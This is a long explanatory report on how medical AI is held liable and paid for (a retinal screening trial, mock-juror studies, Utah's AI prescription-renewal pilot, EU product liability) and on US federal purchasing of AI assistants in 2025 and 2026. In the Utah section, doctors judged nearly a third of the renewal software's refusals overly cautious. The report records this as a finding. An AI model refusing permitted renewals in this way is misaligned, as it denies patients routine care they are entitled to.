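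A randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre for young people tested whether the software gets more patients examined. One group had the AI test during a visit, while the other was referred to an eye specialist and given some education about the disease. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the 83 in the other group, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Full completion in the AI group was almost automatic because the test was part of the visit, but the software's main benefit is that it spares patients a second appointment. Of the 25 people with an abnormal result, 16 later saw a specialist.

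The trial did not measure whether the test saved anyone's sight. Many of the abnormal results were probably false alarms, because the software flagged 31% of the group, whereas studies cited in *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* found retinopathy in 3% to 6% of young people with type 1 diabetes and 9% to 14% of those in the early years of type 2. Every participant was younger than anyone in the adult trial.

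### Why the maker accepted liability

A family doctor usually can't read a retinal photograph, so she can't catch the software's mistakes. If she were liable for them, buying the system would mean taking on a risk she couldn't reduce. IDx, which made the software, knew how often it was wrong and could improve it, so the company accepted liability for wrong results in its contracts and carried malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argued that any company selling autonomous diagnosis should do the same, and the American Medical Association adopted a similar policy in 2019. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx's arrangement as innovative but exceptional.

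A company can also use measured error rates to estimate the cost of its liability. Suppose its software misses 30 patients per 1,000 tests, and one in every 1,000 missed patients wins $300,000. The company would expect one such payment for every 33,000 tests, or about $9 a test. A company that sells hundreds of thousands of tests can build that into its price. The clinic is still liable for its own mistakes, such as failing to tell a patient about an abnormal result.

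### A billing code, and little use

American doctors bill insurers with numbered codes that the AMA maintains. Before the AI test had its own code, a clinic could buy the software but had no standard way to charge for using it.

*A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how support for payment grew after the FDA's decision. In 2020 the American Diabetes Association endorsed autonomous AI for the eye exam in its care standards. The body that rates the quality of US health insurers also began to count AI exams in the share of diabetic members tested, so insurers could raise their scores by paying for them. The AMA's code, 92229, came into use in 2021, and Medicare began to pay for the test nationally that year.

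*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* describes an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. The system's maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, but that figure doesn't show how many patients they test.

Most other medical AI is also rarely billed to insurers. A 2023 study of US insurance claims, whose abstract is on Digital Diagnostics' website, found that only two kinds of AI device, those for diabetic retinopathy and those for coronary artery disease, had passed 10,000 claims. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by July 2025. Claims understate use because they don't include software that hospitals run without a billing code. They are a better guide to where doctors use the billed devices, which was mostly in richer, metropolitan areas with academic hospitals. An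 eye test that needs no specialist would probably do more good where specialists are scarce.

### What a patient has to prove

The eye test's contract settles liability in advance, but most medical AI only advises a doctor, who makes the decision and can be sued for it. To win a negligence case in the United States, a patient has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the treatment fell below the standard of care, that this caused an injury, and that she suffered a loss as a result. The two sides rarely dispute the duty. They mostly argue about the standard of care and the cause, and each calls expert witnesses to tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done.

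The law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this test to AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They considered whether the AI recommends standard or unusual care, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor follows it.

| AI's advice | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Good outcome | Patient harmed, doctor liable |
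| Standard care, but wrong | Patient harmed, doctor not liable | Good outcome |
| Unusual care, and right | Good outcome | Patient harmed, doctor not liable |
| Unusual care, but wrong | Patient harmed, doctor liable | Good outcome |

The doctor is liable only when she departs from standard care and the patient comes to harm. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 90. If the doctor always follows the advice, ten patients come to harm and each has a case against her. If she always ignores it, 90 patients get worse treatment than they could have had, but none can show that she was negligent. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported the professors' concern that doctors would use AI only to confirm decisions they had already made, and so lose the benefit of a program that outperforms them.

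This calculation changes once using the AI becomes standard care, because the situation in the third row of the table could then lead to liability too. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist quoted by MDedge, gives the example of software that detects blood clots in the lung. If using it became standard, a doctor who missed a clot without it could be at legal risk, though Jha said medicine had not reached that stage.

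Professional bodies can speed up the change. Price and colleagues urged them to evaluate algorithms themselves, and the diabetes association did something similar when it endorsed the AI eye exam. A doctor who uses the exam can now cite a published guideline.

Courts occasionally require a test before it is standard medical practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists liable for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, although specialists did not routinely test people under 40. The court decided that the profession's standard was too low because the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed the ruling, but a patient whose doctor had not used a cheap and accurate AI test could make the same argument.

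### What mock jurors decide

In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how a representative sample of 2,000 US adults judged doctors who use AI. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice in favour of standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Price and colleagues describe the law as strongly favouring doctors who keep to standard care, more so than these participants did.

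Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported a larger effect in *NEJM AI* in 2025. About 1,300 adults read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. In different versions, the radiologist had no AI, used AI that also missed the problem, or disagreed with AI that had flagged it.

| Share of participants who sided with the patient | No AI | AI also missed it | AI flagged it |
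|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the radiologist, but an AI that made the same mistake did not reliably protect the radiologist, since the differences between the first two columns could be due to chance. In further versions, participants also learned how often the AI's alarms were false. This cut the share siding with the patient to about half in the brain-bleed case but made little difference in the cancer case.

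These results suggest that software that saves a record of every flag gives patients evidence against radiologists who overrule the software. If nine out of ten flags are false, a careful radiologist overrules most of them and may be sued over one she wrongly overrules. The safest course for her legally is to order another scan whenever the software raises a flag, which costs money and exposes patients to more radiation.

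The experiments are a rough guide to real trials. Participants read a short summary and decided alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The difference in verdicts between the versions is more believable than the percentages themselves. Real juries would probably not side with 56% of patients, but a flag that a doctor ignored would be damaging evidence in any courtroom.

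### A fee per reading, a fixed payment or nothing extra

Even with liability settled, a clinic has to pay for the software. Suppose a clinic gives its 500 diabetic patients a yearly AI eye test that costs $30 a patient for the software, camera and staff time. The tests would cost $15,000 a year and prevent $20,000 of later eye treatment.

| How the insurer pays the clinic | Clinic's gain from testing | Insurer's gain from testing |
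|---|---|---|
| $45 for each test | $7,500 | −$2,500 |
| Fixed yearly sum per patient, covering all care | $5,000 | none |
| Usual visit fee, nothing extra for the test | −$15,000 | $20,000 |

The test saves $5,000 overall in every row, but the clinic has a reason to offer it only in the first two. That reason is less certain in the second row because the savings come years later, when the patient may have moved to another clinic.

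Fixed payments favour software that saves the provider money quickly. Under Medicare's fixed payments for inpatient stays, a hospital usually earns nothing more for running an AI on a scan, so Medicare adds a temporary payment for some new technologies. In 2020 it agreed to pay up to $1,040 a patient for Viz.ai software that alerts specialists to a suspected stroke. These extra payments last two or three years, after which the hospital has to recover the software's cost through shorter stays or more patients.

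A fee per reading has the opposite weakness, because it can encourage doctors to use software more than patients need. It is also hard to set, since software costs a lot to develop but very little to run for each additional use. If a company needs $5m a year to maintain a product, it has to charge $500 a use with 10,000 uses a year, but only $5 with a million. If use grows, a fee that is fair in the first year may be far too high five years later.

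Medicare's payments to doctors also produce a ratchet effect like the one in the first section. Medicare sets its fees partly by how long a service takes, so a radiologist who reads scans twice as fast with AI keeps the gain until Medicare reviews the fee. For 2026 Medicare cut the value it puts on doctors' work by 2.5% for most services not billed by time, on the assumption that doctors had become more efficient. The cut applies whether or not a doctor has bought AI. Because she can't avoid it by turning the software down, it deters her less than a review of her own practice would.

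Most fees will fall in 2027 for a different reason. Medicare sets a fee by multiplying a service's relative value by a dollar amount that it updates each year. The final rule that CMS issued on 4 November 2026 lowers that amount for most doctors by 2.3%, from about $33.40 to $32.63 (Blake 2026, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*). The fee for a test with a relative value of 1.4 would fall from $46.76 to $45.68, but the software company does not have to lower its price.

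CMS also wants a more consistent way of paying for the software itself. In July 2026 it proposed a payment category, "Software as a Medical Service", in its hospital outpatient rules for 2027. The category covers programs that analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. Becker's Payer Issues, in *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*, calls it the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for these products. A companion proposal would move laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm from the laboratory fee schedule to the physician fee schedule, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*. A standard structure would help companies predict income when deciding what to build, but it would not necessarily raise fees.

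### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than the federal government in letting AI do a doctor's work. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign temporary agreements that relax state rules for a single company. In October 2025 it signed one with Doctronic, a startup whose software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

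A patient proves her identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The software then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. They would then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

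The state agreed not to take licensing action against Doctronic, or against the doctor whose name appears on a renewal, for relying on the software, but patients kept every right to sue. Doctronic agreed to cover any claims against the state that arose from the company's work. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic also bought a malpractice policy covering the AI, which the company says holds the software to the same legal standards as a doctor.

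The policy protected patients less than it appeared to, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* pointed this out in March 2026. Malpractice insurance generally pays only what the insured party legally owes, so if a court upheld the disclaimer, an injured patient could get nothing from the company or its insurer. Slides that the State of Utah later presented to its medical board list changes to the terms "to clarify liability". The state's current rules, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, forbid companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. They also require each company to insure against AI errors, or set aside its own money for them, before it enrols a patient.

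Even so, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in June 2026 that courts had not worked out how to divide the blame between the company and the doctor who signs, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the trial agreement only after it was made, and 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the trial. State officials refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the trial already met the standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

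Doctronic's doctors reviewed the software's decisions during the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed recommendations, at least one of the two doctors had approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors considered 31% of the software's refusals, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. These figures are reassuring about safety, though the sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company. Officials said after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that they had no robust evidence of benefit.

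After seven months, a doctor was still approving every renewal. The state had made the next stage harder to reach by requiring 250 renewals for each group of drugs instead of 250 overall. The insurance had not yet covered a renewal that no doctor had checked, so the trial can't show how insurers would price that risk or whether patients would get compensation.

The state can't waive federal law, which might treat the software as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah has since approved a trial by Nolla Health in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne creams, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes Sara Gerke, one of the three law professors, asking whether that system needs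 federal review. A company that relies on the FDA's restraint could lose its business if the agency decided to intervene.

### The European Union treats software as a product

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation from the company that made the software. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it clearly covers software, including AI, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

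Under the directive, a patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely to be right. The company remains responsible for faults that its later updates introduce, and it can't use its terms of service to escape liability, as Doctronic originally tried to do.

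Most disputes will probably be over the word "defective". A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and no diagnostic test is perfect. A patient whose disease the eye test missed might lose if the maker had accurately stated that the test misses 13% of cases. She would have a much better case if an update had raised the actual rate to 25%. The directive therefore protects patients best against software that performs worse than its maker promised.

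Each European country still applies its own negligence law to doctors and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A doctor who follows an AI's unusual advice therefore still faces the problem that Price and colleagues described, although her patient may now prefer to sue the software company.

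### Does liability deter useful AI?

The argument that liability deters useful AI is strongest for software that advises doctors. Negligence law protects doctors who keep to standard care, so following an AI's advice to depart from it is risky. The mock-juror results suggest that overruling an AI is also risky, so a doctor may prefer not to have the software. Liability can also deter companies. A startup that must insure against every patient's injury may never launch a product that would have prevented more injuries than it caused.

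The eye test is the main evidence for the opposite view. A family doctor would have had good reason to refuse a diagnosis that she couldn't check but would be liable for, and the maker's promise to accept liability removed that objection. Clear rules help only if they put the liability on someone who can reduce the errors. If a clear law made family doctors pay for every mistake the software made, few of them would buy the software.

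But the eye test reached fewer than 5% of diabetic patients, so liability is probably not the main obstacle. The only other kind of AI with more than 10,000 claims estimates from a scan how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow. With this software, such as HeartFlow's, a doctor interprets the result and remains responsible for the decision, unlike with the eye test. Insurers pay separately for the software and the doctor's interpretation. The comparison covers only two products, and claims records can't include software without a billing code, but it suggests that payment has affected the use of medical AI in the United States more than liability has.

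Liability probably matters more than payment to whether a company can offer a diagnosis with no doctor involved. The product needs a company that will answer for its mistakes, an insurer that will cover them, or both. Payment affects how many clinics use the product, as do practical matters such as whether a small practice can afford the camera and has someone free to take the pictures.

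## The US federal government buys generative AI, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered US federal agencies a year's use of an AI assistant for $1 or less. These assistants run on generative AI, which writes text or computer code in response to a request. The offers began to run out in the autumn of 2026, and agencies now have to decide whether the tools are worth paying more for.

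### The ordinary route for a software supplier

A software company usually starts by winning a place on a government-wide contract. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose prices and terms the GSA has negotiated in advance. A place in the catalogue doesn't guarantee any sales. An agency that wants software normally invites several of the listed suppliers to compete for its order, a process that can take months.

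If the software runs online, the supplier also needs security authorisation through a programme called FedRAMP. An independent assessor checks the product against a long list of security controls, and officials then decide whether agencies may use it. The process has often taken more than a year and can cost a supplier more than $1m. Until recently, most suppliers also needed an agency to sponsor their application, so a company with no government customers had to find an agency willing to commit to a product before the agency could use it.

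Federal law also overrides parts of an ordinary software licence. A federal agency generally cannot agree to cover the supplier's legal costs or let a subscription renew automatically, as a private customer may, because it generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided. The supplier also accepts rules on audits, records and foreign equipment that few of its other customers impose. Large companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily. If lawyers and assessors cost $1.5m, a company that sells the government $100m of software spends 1.5% of those sales on them, while a start-up expecting $1m of sales would lose money.

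Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, studied whether such rules discourage AI companies from selling to the Pentagon. Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms of varying size and defence experience, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. The questions covered topics such as the speed of awards, ownership of intellectual property and the use of a firm's AI for lethal purposes.

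The firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract rules, which Bowne ranks among the most significant obstacles to working with it. They preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on. Bowne recommends wider use of "other transactions", agreements that Congress lets the Pentagon make outside most purchasing rules. The fixed-price order of 2026 favors less flexible contracts for much of this work.

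The study measured opinions, and suppliers rarely speak well of a customer's paperwork. It does not show how many firms avoided government work because of it. The interviewees were drawn from the survey's respondents, so companies with no interest in government were probably under-represented. Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before most agencies had considered buying a chatbot.

### The shortcuts of 2025

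On 3 April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued two memoranda on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* instructed agencies to remove barriers to using AI and gave them a year to apply safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, to "high-impact" systems that affect people's rights or safety. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* instructed them to buy through competition and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also warned them against contracts that would make it hard to change supplier.

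The same month, the GSA launched OneGov, a programme under which it negotiates one deal with a software maker for the whole government, so that agencies do not each have to bargain with a reseller. In early August it added OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to the Multiple Award Schedule, and within weeks it had announced their offers. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency, and Google charged $0.47. Other companies followed, including Elon Musk's xAI at $0.42 per agency.

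Prices this low also let agencies buy without inviting competing offers, which was allowed for purchases below $10,000. An agency could order an assistant for a dollar in an afternoon, while the same order at a commercial price might have taken months.

Security approval became faster too. In March 2025 FedRAMP, which the GSA runs, began replacing much of its paperwork with automated checks and began testing an approval route that needs no sponsor. That August it gave AI assistants priority. Agencies could already use some of the same models through Amazon and Microsoft cloud services approved under the older process.

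The largest AI companies arrived quickly, which fits Bowne's finding that the rules had been an obstacle. But unlike most start-ups, these companies could afford to give their product away for a year. Such an offer can benefit a company because staff who learn to work with its assistant may prefer to keep it, and because the company gains a record of government work to show other customers. USAi, the GSA's own platform for trying out models, was also free when it opened in August 2025, but agencies had to pay for it by October 2026.

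### From a dollar a year to payment by use

In September 2026, OpenAI's new deal with the GSA replaced its flat fee with payment by use, while the Anthropic and Google offers neared expiry (Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic extended its $1 offer until the end of October, then also switched to payment by use. Its new deal gives agencies 40% off the price of tokens, with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Google's $0.47 offer was due to end on 15 November, and no replacement terms were public in late October.

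The GSA argues for payment by use because the bill "scales with actual use". An agency with 10,000 staff would pay $2.4m a year for licences at $20 a month each, even if hardly anyone opened the tool. If only 1,000 people used it, at $5 of tokens a month each, payment by use would cost $60,000 a year. The bill would also show the agency how much its staff were using the tool.

The problem comes when use grows. Suppose the same agency has $2.4m appropriated for AI in a year that begins in October. Most staff ask a few questions a day, which costs $5 a month per person. A few hundred use the assistant to work through long documents or write software, which costs $300 a month per person. In April, more staff learn to use it this way.

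| | Heavy users | Other users | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to March | 500 at $300 | 9,500 at $5 | $197,500 |
| From April | 1,000 at $300 | 9,000 at $5 | $345,000 |

At the first rate, the agency would spend $2.37m over the year, just within its budget. By the end of March it has spent $1.185m and has $1.215m left, which will run out in mid-July at the new rate. Keeping the service going until the end of September would cost another $855,000, although 95% of the staff use the tool exactly as they did before.

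A private firm could pay the extra $855,000 if the work was worth it, and the Postal Service could do so from postage revenue. But a federal official who commits more money than Congress has provided breaks the Antideficiency Act. The agency could move money from another purpose, if its appropriation allows that, or ask Congress for more, which is slow. Otherwise it has to limit use, and the obvious people to limit are the heavy users, who have found the most uses for the tool. If the agency sets aside $855,000 in advance and use does not grow, it will face the usual rush to spend the money at year-end.

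A discount makes the bill smaller but no easier to predict. With 40% off, an agency whose use grows by two-thirds pays as much as its original use would have cost at full price. Wilkinson reports that the research firm Gartner finds such costs difficult to forecast, partly because suppliers do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Payment by use probably satisfies the fixed-price order, because the price of each token is fixed, but the total bill still depends on how many tokens the agency uses.

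A flat fee for each user moves this risk to the supplier, which is one reason suppliers are dropping flat fees. At $20 a month, the supplier would lose $280 a month in token sales on each heavy user in the example. An agency that pays by use can get some of the same protection by setting a monthly limit for each office and raising it only when a manager can say what the extra use is for. This takes staff time, and it works only if the supplier's software reports spending promptly.

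The change was harder because agencies had sent the White House their budget requests for the year starting in October 2026 about twelve months in advance, just after the dollar offers began. Many probably asked for little or nothing for AI assistants, and then had to find the money in the first weeks of the new year.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Factors other than price could also end an agency's use of a model. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

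In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's Claude in the department's systems was a significant "supply chain risk", a label officials had mainly associated with foreign suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

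The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential military operations, according to Eastman (2026) in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative law blog. In the Pentagon's view, the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and officials who answer to the president and Congress should decide how to act within those limits. It also held that a commander who has planned an operation around a tool cannot stop to negotiate with its maker.

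Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human control. It also feared that the government could use AI to build detailed pictures of Americans' lives from data it may lawfully buy, because the law had not caught up with the technology. An "all lawful uses" term would not have stopped either practice if the law allowed it.

The company sued in two courts because the government had used more than one legal power. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the measures before her were "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She permanently blocked the risk label before her, the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. *The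 Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this as the main point of the ruling. Under the ruling, the government may reject a supplier's terms but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing to change them.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the second case, which concerned a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, whether in the department's own systems or in its contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that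 he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but civilian agencies can buy it.

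Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, so the remaining dispute is about what else the government may do. If a company can lose its other customers for refusing one contract term, selling to the government becomes riskier for every supplier. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. But the Pentagon's right to drop a supplier would be of little use if the supplier's product could stay in its systems through a contractor.

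### The GSA's AI contract clause

The GSA put a similar demand into a draft contract clause for civilian purchases in March 2026, within days of the Pentagon's decision. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the provision "clearly written in response" to the dispute. The GSA rewrote the clause in June and again before it took effect on 19 October.

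| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes set out in the contract | The June limit appears to remain |
| Government data | Government owns it, and suppliers may not train models on it | Same, but suppliers keep material they already owned | Also protects records that reveal how the government works |
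| American-made systems | No foreign AI or AI components | Suppliers "maximize" use of models from US companies | Preference remains, with exceptions for open software |
| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing a system | No limit | Only after a warning, with a limit set by the official | At most 25% of the order |

#### March

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract and barred AI systems from refusing to answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It did not require suppliers to retrain a model. A supplier would have had to switch off a filter that blocked lawful requests, but it is unclear what the supplier would have had to do if the model itself had learned to refuse them.

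The draft gave the government ownership of everything its staff put into the system, everything the system produced, and any version of the model that the supplier customised for the government. If a supplier adapted its model to read tax forms for the government, for example, it could not have used that work for anyone else. The draft also made the supplier responsible for the conduct of any other company whose AI it used, even if the two had no subcontract.

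The ban on foreign components drew some of the strongest objections. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, pointed out in *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that even American companies use cloud services, training data and developers abroad, and open-source software written by people in many countries. The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* that commercial information technology is exempt from the Buy American Act, and that OMB's memorandum had made buying American AI only a policy.

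Suppliers also faced legal risks that were hard to price. Under the draft, if an agency ended a contract because a model broke the government's "unbiased AI principles", the supplier would have had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system. The principles came from a July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI, and the draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma". A supplier could not easily have proved that a model was neutral, and the GSA could have tested it with secret questions. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, existing suppliers would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place on the schedule. False claims about compliance could also have led to triple damages.

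#### June

The GSA conceded most of these points. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a narrower clause that applied only when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handled government data. The clause exempted models built into common products such as word processors. The government's licence covered only the purposes in the contract, and suppliers could use foreign-made parts that did not create security risks.

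Suppliers now had to pay for removing a system only if they failed to fix a problem after a written warning. The official had to cap that cost in advance as a percentage of the contract's value, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

The new draft created a different problem. It divided the companies behind an AI product into four roles, including the developer that trains the model and the operator that runs it, and required the main supplier to pass on a set of duties to each. But a developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, and a supplier that uses such a model may have no contract through which to impose duties on the developer. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the softer rule on foreign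 ownership but called these duties unworkable for such developers.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the June draft. Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that duties should follow the government's data, regardless of who built the model. Four civil liberties groups objected to the bias principles because they feared officials could use them to put political pressure on suppliers.

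#### October

The final clause largely adopted Nvidia's suggestion. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a supplier now has to pass its duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. It does not have to pass on the rules about foreign control for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose makers publish the weights, code and training data. Models with only their weights published are not exempt, and these make up most freely downloadable models because few developers publish their training data.

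Will's account of the changes does not mention any to the narrower licence in the June draft. But the clause takes precedence over a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict, as Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so it could still override a restriction in a company's usage policy if the contract covers the use in question. Unlike the June draft, the clause expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

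The data protection now also covers what the GSA calls "government usage context". For example, if a supplier's logs showed that a regulator's staff had asked about one bank 400 times in a week, the logs could reveal an investigation without containing any of the questions. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University had proposed a similar test at a public meeting in July.

The cap on removal costs makes a supplier's risk easier to calculate. On a $2m order, the supplier would pay at most $500,000. But the government can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension lasted only until the supplier had fixed the problem. A company selling tokens with no minimum purchase therefore cannot count on any income from the contract.

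Most of the bias language has gone. Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective, and must supply documents on the bias principles if the government asks. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman, who considers the original requirement unworkable, welcomed the change. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved, because the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and has not defined the phrase.

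The GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it act before completing formal rulemaking. It can withdraw the clause the same way, and the formal rulemaking will include another round of public comments, so suppliers that have already rewritten their subcontracts may have to do so again.

### Did the low prices lead to lasting use?

The $1 offers let agencies try AI assistants without much risk of wasting money on licences. The federal government had paid far more to speed up the adoption of electronic patient records, whereas this time suppliers bore most of the cost. But the offers did not cover training staff, connecting data or checking the results.

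At a price of $1, officials also don't need to ask whether staff use the tool and what they get from it, as they would if they had to find $2.4m. Widespread adoption during the offers therefore shows that agencies were willing to try the assistants. Spending at real prices will be better evidence of how much agencies value them, but that evidence barely exists yet because the first new deals date only from September and October 2026.

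An agency might keep paying for a tool because it depends on it and cannot easily switch. Suppose switching would cost $1m in retraining and rebuilding, and a rival would save the agency $300,000 a year. The agency would need more than three years to recover the cost, by which time both companies would have replaced their models several times. OMB warned agencies in April 2025 to avoid this kind of dependence. FedScoop has reported questions about a contract that the Department of Health and Human Services awarded to Anthropic without competition. The department may have had good reasons, and there is no evidence that the cheap offer led to the award, but such awards are worth watching as the offers end.

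Contract terms seem to have deterred the largest suppliers less than the objections to the March draft suggested. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed new deals with the GSA in the weeks around the final clause. But by then the GSA had dropped the terms that suppliers disliked most, so the deals do not show that companies would have accepted the March draft. Smaller suppliers have fewer lawyers and less reason to accept the remaining burden.

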